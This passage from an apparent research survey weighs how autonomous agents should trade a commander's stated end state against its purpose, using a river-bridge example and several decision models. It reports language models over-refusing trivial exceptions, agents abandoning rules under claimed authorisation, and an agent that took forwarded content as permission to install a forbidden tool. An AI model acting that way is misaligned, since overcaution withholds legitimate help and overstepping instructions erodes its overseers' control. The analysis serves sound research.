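| Army scale of intent, 2017 | Tasks, priorities, end state | Purpose blurred with end state | Literature review | Stays unless someone adds the purpose |
| Army agent displays, 2019 | Weights on outcomes | Operator keeps the reasons | Studies of three military tasks | Goes south if the operator changes the weights |
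| Underwater vehicle | Goals formed by rules | No purpose | 31 trials, all correct | Needs a rule about bridges |
| Air-combat agent | Weighted desires | No separate purpose | 165 wins and 5 losses in 200 battles | Goes south if a desire covers the column |
| Autonomous Squad Member | Teammates' inferred goals | No statement of intent | One scripted scenario | Would follow the soldiers |
| Agent Operating System | Goal, constraints, success criteria | No field for purpose | No large-scale evaluation | Needs a new record or wider authority |
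| Sifakis's framework | Goals | Mission is a set of goals | Conceptual proposal | Goes south if a broader goal covers the column |
| Standing mandate | Commitments and authority | Mandate gives no reasons | Theory only | Asks, waits or acts within its mandate |

The underwater vehicle and the air-combat agent have the best figures, but neither has a separate statement of purpose. Their designers had anticipated the kinds of surprise in the tests, so the good results don't show what either agent would do when its orders stopped making sense. A more direct experiment would be to give the same agent two versions of an order, one with the purpose and one without, and then open a South Bridge partway through the mission. If the agent behaved the same way both times, it was storing the purpose without using it.

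## Which part should yield when they conflict

An agent that changes course when South Bridge opens needs a rule for letting one part of the order give way to another. A designer who wants to use all three parts has at least four options: rank the parts strictly, put a value on each and trade them off, treat the end state as a default that the purpose can override, or treat the end state as evidence about a purpose the agent doesn't fully know.

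### A strict order of priority

Suppose the designer ranks the purpose first, then the end state, the key tasks and finally the soldiers' losses. The agent compares plans on the purpose alone and considers the other criteria, in order, only to break a tie. This approach is attractive because nobody has to supply weights. On the midnight figures, South gives the column its best chance, so the company goes south.

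In *GUBS*, Freire and Delgado (2017) studied a two-part version, in which the agent maximises the probability of reaching its goal and only then minimises cost. They proved that this agent will accept an arbitrarily large increase in cost for an arbitrarily small gain in probability. In one of their examples, this strict priority makes the agent choose a plan with a 0.9 chance of success and an expected cost of 1,000 over one with a 0.89 chance and an expected cost of 1.

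The lower ranks have the same problem. Exact ties are rare when results are uncertain, so the agent follows one line of the commander's order and ignores the rest. For example, it prefers a plan with a 0.90 chance for the column and no chance of the end state to a plan with a 0.89 chance for the column and a 0.8 chance of the end state.

Plans do tie when none of them can achieve the purpose, and the rule then fails in a different way. If shelling has ruined the road, no plan gets the column through, so all plans tie on the purpose. The agent then compares them on the end state, and the company attacks a bridge that is no longer useful.

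### A weighted trade-off

The usual alternative is to give failure a fixed penalty and minimise expected cost. Freire and Delgado model this by letting the agent give up at any time for a penalty *D*. Suppose *D* is 100, a safe plan costs 150 and always works, and a gamble costs 10 and works 60 percent of the time. The agent gambles, because the gamble's expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 50, compared with 100 for giving up and 150 for the safe plan. With *D* at 1,000 it would choose the safe plan, but for any *D* there is some problem in which the agent prefers the plan that is less likely to succeed.

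Freire and Delgado count this as a fault, because a designer who wants the goal to come first has to reset *D* for each problem. A commander might disagree, because giving up is the right decision if relieving the town would lose more lives than it could save.

Their own model, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantic), puts bounds on the cost instead:

*U* = *u*(*C*) + *K* if the agent reaches the goal, and *U* = *u*(*C*) if it doesn't.

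Here *u*(*C*) falls as the cost *C* rises but stays between a fixed minimum and maximum. If *K* exceeds the gap between them, the agent prefers any course of events that reaches the goal to any that doesn't. The model also limits how much probability of success the agent will give up to reduce *C*. If the gap is 1, the agent can prefer a plan with success probability *P*′ to one with a higher probability *P* only if *P*′/*P* is greater than *K*/(1 + *K*).

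At the river, the goal could be the column's arrival, with losses, an unheld North Bridge and an empty ridge counted as costs. North's chance of getting the column there divided by South's is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, so a *K* of 1.25 or more guarantees that the agent never prefers North to South. Split's chance divided by South's is about 0.89, so the same guarantee against Split needs a *K* of at least 8. The designer can set these limits without knowing what the costs will be, which isn't possible with a fixed penalty.

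But the bound makes further losses hardly count after heavy losses, because a function that keeps falling but never passes a minimum has to flatten out. A company that had already lost fifty soldiers would risk another ten more readily than a fresh company would, which few commanders would want.

### The end state as a default

People often give instructions that they expect others to break in the right circumstances. *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (Boutilier, 1994) develops a logic for such instructions. In one example, a supplier prefers to deliver parts within 24 hours, but not when the customer's account is overdue, unless the customer is important enough.

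He writes *I*(*B* | *A*), "ideally *B*, given *A*", when *B* holds in all the most preferred situations in which *A* holds. For the river, let *N* mean that the company holds North Bridge, *S* that South Bridge is open, and *R* that another unit relies on North Bridge:

```
I(N)
I(¬N | S)
I(N | S ∧ R)
```

The agent uses the preference that fits everything it knows. It attacks North Bridge by default, goes south if South Bridge is open, and returns to North Bridge if it also learns that someone else needs South Bridge.

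By one of the logic's theorems, the first two lines together imply *I*(¬*S*), meaning that ideally South Bridge is not open. Such an inference makes sense in another of Boutilier's examples, where a robot should bring coffee, or tea if the urn is empty, because an empty urn is bad news. It is wrong here because an open South Bridge is good news. The designer can avoid the problem by changing the first line to *I*(*N* | ¬*S*) and adding that South Bridge is normally defended. Boutilier ranks situations separately by how normal they are, so the agent can assume the bridge is defended until a patrol reports otherwise. But his rankings of normality and preference share no scale, so the agent still can't weigh a fairly likely report against a fairly large benefit.

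People seem to treat many limits as defaults. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave the same decisions to 303 people and to language models from 2024 and 2025. In one scenario, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Of the human participants, 92.3 percent bought it, while the models nearly always refused. In another scenario, most people approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside a shop's delivery area, but 90.6 percent refused one 15 miles outside it.

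Asking models to reason from an ethical theory made little difference. Training them on people's explanations of their own decisions helped much more, and with OpenAI's models, 50 explanations were enough to improve decisions in unrelated scenarios. But the flour is an easy case for an exception, because nobody else had made plans that depended on the friend's $10 limit.

Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, tried a prompt that made GPT-4o classify each rule as a hard constraint or a soft guideline before deciding whether to break it. The model gave the answer Khan had chosen in advance in 19 of 20 scenarios, compared with 16 without the prompt. A difference of three scenarios is too small to be more than illustrative. In the one miss, the model refused to switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance, which Khan had marked as acceptable.

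Someone would have to make the same classification for the river order, which doesn't show whether "the company holds North Bridge" is a constraint or a guideline. Software developers have a similar problem. According to *Willful Disobedience* (2026), they lack a clear way to separate the commands in a prompt from the advice.

### The end state as evidence

A stated goal may be only a first attempt to describe what someone wants. In an example from the literature on qualitative decision theory, a man tells a financial planner that he wants to retire at 60, but he dislikes every plan the planner sketches. When the planner asks why he chose 60, he has no good reason, and he turns out to have much stronger reasons to keep his salary and benefits. He puts the question off for five years or more and resolves to get more out of his work. A planner who had treated "retired at 60" as a goal condition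 would have produced a valid plan for something the client didn't want.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns a similar idea into a calculation. Its agent treats the reward function it receives as evidence about the one its designer intended, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer expected. In the paper's example, an engineer designs a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and the robot then encounters lava. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so the robot cannot tell from the reward it was given whether the engineer would want it to avoid lava. In simulation, this agent avoided the lava far more reliably than one that took the reward literally.

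The central assumption is that designers tend to choose rewards that would work well in the situations they expect. Applied to orders, it becomes

*P*(order | aim) ∝ exp(*β* × how well the order would serve that aim on the expected facts),

where *β* measures how good the commander is at writing orders. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the commander wants the column in the town and a 0.1 probability that the commander wants North Bridge for its own sake. The commander could have written either "North Bridge" or "a bridge". If the commander believed that South Bridge was out of reach, both wordings would have sent the company to North Bridge. The choice between them carries no information, and the probabilities stay the same.

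Now suppose the commander had already seen the midnight figures. Writing "a bridge" would have sent the company south and given the column a 0.9 chance instead of 0.5, yet the commander still wrote "North Bridge". With *β* at 5, a commander who cared only about the column would write "North Bridge" with probability 0.12, and one who wanted the bridge itself would do so with probability 0.98. Bayes' rule then raises the probability that the commander wants the bridge itself from 0.10 to 0.48.

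If the agent averages each plan's chance of success over the two aims, it picks South in the first situation, which averages 0.81 against 0.77 for Split. In the second situation it picks Split, which averages 0.66 against 0.64 for North and 0.47 for South. So the same order can justify different actions depending on what the commander knew when writing it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' agent selects the plan with the best worst case across the possible aims, because averaging across them would discard its uncertainty about the aim. This works well at the village across North Bridge, where clearing it on foot is acceptable under both aims and shelling it is acceptable under only one. But the agent would also pass up a good surprise, an open South Bridge, as long as there is any chance that the commander wants North Bridge itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent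 avoids good surprises as well as bad ones.

This design also lets the agent treat the stated purpose as uncertain. If the agent's list of possible aims includes helping the people in the town, the agent has a reason to stop when the town turns out to be empty. But someone has to include that aim in the list. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, likewise assumes that the agent starts with probabilities over the possible true rewards.

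### Asking about the aim

The man with the retirement plan changed his mind during the conversation, so an agent could not have found his answer by inference alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expected that asking the designer questions would be essential.

An agent then has to know when to ask. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent samples several readings of the user's goal and predicts its next action under each. If each reading clearly recommends an action but the actions differ, the agent asks the user. If it would be unsure what to do even under a single reading, it checks the facts. At the river, the company should send a patrol to find out whether South Bridge is open, and ask the commander whether crossing there would be acceptable. Li and colleagues classified 19,022 steps from simulated retail and airline tasks. When information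 was missing, it concerned the world in 89.1 percent of cases and the user in the rest.

A planner can schedule a clarifying question like any other action. *GIST-CMTF* (2026) models clarification as an action whose precondition is an ambiguous goal and whose effect is a specified one. In the river example, the designer could add a working radio as a precondition and let the planner schedule the call.

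An agent may get an answer and still misunderstand the aim. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, call a stated goal misaligned if some sequence of actions would achieve it without achieving everything the person wants. They gave language models planning problems with some of the goals missing, along with the plan the person expected. None of the models asked a question unless told to. When they did ask, another language model, playing the person, sometimes answered wrongly.

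Asking helped in some domains. Gemma-4-26B's share of fully correct answers on block-stacking problems rose from 13 to 42 percent. But Qwen3.5-27B's share fell from 52 to 37 percent on problems about planetary rovers. Across all domains, the share of Qwen's answers that included goals the person didn't hold rose from 11 to 36 percent. These are fairly small models, and Sikes and Sreedharan did not test the leading commercial ones.

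### Whether the purpose should win

The argument for putting the purpose first is that the commander chose the end state only as a means to it, and a means should be dropped when a better one is available. South Bridge now serves the purpose better, so the company should go south.

The last step is hard to dispute, but the "only" is doubtful. The commander may have wanted North Bridge for tomorrow as well. Even if the commander wanted it only for the column, other people have since read the order. The U.S. Army expects staffs and subordinate leaders to base their plans on the intent and use it to coordinate their efforts, so other people soon depend on an end state that began purely as a means.

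Suppose a medical unit plans to evacuate wounded soldiers over North Bridge at 0630. Let the column's arrival be worth 10, give the bridge no value of its own, and let *r* be the harm to the medical unit if the company has not achieved the end state. With the midnight probabilities, the expected losses are 5 + 0.2*r* for North, 2 + 0.5*r* for Split and 1 + *r* for South.

| Harm to the medical unit (*r*) | North | Split | South | Best plan |
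|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | South |
| 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 6 | Split |
| 12 | 7.4 | 8 | 13 | North |

South stops being the best plan once *r* passes 2, and North becomes the best once *r* passes 10. The bridge is still only a means, but now two groups need it. The purpose still takes priority if it is read broadly enough to include the wounded, whom the higher commander also wants out, but the company's order mentions only the column.

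The company has only a partial view and may not know about the medical unit at all. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved that when a person's orders are imperfect, a robot that correctly infers what the person wants can do better than one that always obeys. But in their simulations, a robot whose model left out something the person cared about could do worse than an obedient one. Including irrelevant considerations was much safer, because it made the robot more obedient and the robot still did better than one that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure whether anyone relies on North Bridge should therefore include that possibility in the agent's model.

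Milli and colleagues also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether any preferences it can represent would explain them. If many of the orders don't fit any such preferences, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. But a partial view doesn't justify obeying every order forever, because the agent may see something its commander can't, as the company can see South Bridge when headquarters can't.

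Another argument for the end state is that the commander can check it at 0600, six hours before anyone will know whether going south served the purpose. Also, if an agent may act on its own judgement, other people can influence that judgement. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), some models kept a rule however it was worded, while others dropped it when the wording was weaker than a command. Compliance collapsed when a manager claimed to authorise an exemption or the board demanded lower costs. A commander therefore could not rely on the rigidity that DiSorbo and colleagues found.

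The agent may also misread the purpose. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent with a general instruction to be resourceful and a specific one not to install a certain tool. After it received forwarded content and took an ambiguous message as permission, it followed the general instruction. This is a single incident, and "be resourceful" is much vaguer than getting a column to a town by noon, but we should expect this kind of mistake from an agent that lets broad aims override specific instructions.

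OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, takes a middle position. According to the passage that *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, a model should consider the intent behind an instruction and resolve conflicts by what the higher authority and the overall purpose imply, but should not try to benefit humanity directly unless told to. By analogy, the military company could use the purpose to decide which bridge the commander would want, but not to take over the relief column and drive it into town.

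The objection about reliance seems the strongest, because it can apply even when the agent has understood everything correctly. The worries about discretion and misreading depend on how good the agent is. A commander can reduce them by wording the exception as a checkable condition, such as "any bridge with an open road to the town", and by requiring the company to report the change.

### The Army's tests for departing from orders

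The Army expects subordinates to follow the plan until they realise that it no longer suits the situation, and then requires them to act on their own initiative. They must consider whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the wider operation, and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent. If there is time, they should report the situation and recommend a course of action before acting. If they can't reach the commander, or the opportunity would pass before they could, they must depart from their orders.

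These rules don't quite settle the South Bridge case. The Army describes initiative as acting within the commander's intent to achieve the desired end state, and going south gives up that end state. But the test of service to the higher commander's intent favors going south, since the higher commander presumably wants the column in the town.

All four designs can estimate whether an action serves the purpose if their model includes the column and runs until noon. Weighing the benefit against the disruption is harder. A strict order can't do this, because coordination with other units either ranks above the purpose and always wins, or ranks below it and almost never counts. A default can include an exception for each unit the designer knows about. An agent that infers the aim can include other units' needs among the possible aims. The weighted trade-off compares the two directly, but someone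 has to supply *r*.

With *r*, the agent can also calculate whether to report and wait. Suppose *r* is 5, and a warning would let the medical unit find another route, reducing *r* to 1. Waiting for confirmation lowers South's chance of getting the column through from 0.9 to 0.85. If the warning is sure to arrive, South's expected loss after the wait is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, which is lower than the 4.5 for Split without waiting. If the warning has a one in ten chance of arriving, South's expected loss rises to 6.1 and Split is better. Often the company needn't wait, since the Army also wants subordinates to report what they intend to do and then carry on unless the commander forbids it.

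If subordinates are unsure whether to contact the commander or seize a fleeting opportunity, the Army tells them to act, provided they can stay within the intent. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots, at least for now, err on the side of obedience instead. Army commanders have trained their subordinates and watched them make decisions in exercises. An agent without a comparable record shouldn't have the same freedom to act when it is unsure.

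### The five cases compared

The first four rows of the table give the results for each representation used alone, with the best wording for the relativised goal. The strict order puts the purpose first. The weighted trade-off counts only the bridge's value to the column and to other units that rely on it. The default has exceptions for an open South Bridge, a useless North Bridge and an unnecessary key task. In the last design, the agent chooses cautiously and asks when the possible aims call for different actions.

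| Design | South Bridge open | Road ruined | Town empty | Ridge unnecessary | Village in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal condition | Attacks North Bridge | Attacks anyway | Attacks anyway | Skips the ridge | May shell |
| Required subgoals | Attacks North Bridge | Attacks anyway | Attacks anyway | Finds no plan | May shell |
| Added penalties | South if losses outweigh the bridge | Attacks if the bridge outweighs losses | Takes the bridge | Skips it if the penalty is small | On foot unless losses are too high |
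| Relativised goal | May drop the goal, with no replacement | May drop the goal | May drop the goal | Needs a separate reason | May shell, then drop the goal |
| Strict priority | Goes south | Attacks anyway | Takes the bridge | Skips the ridge | Clears it on foot |
| Weighted trade-off | South unless others need North Bridge | Stays put unless others need the bridge | Takes the bridge unless only relief counts | Skips it unless others need it | On foot unless losses are too high |
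| Default with exceptions | Goes south | Calls off the attack | Attacks unless an exception applies | Skips the ridge | May shell unless an exception forbids it |
| Evidence of purpose | Asks before going south | Asks if the bridge still matters | Asks, if relief is a possible aim | Skips it if no likely aim needs it | Clears it on foot |
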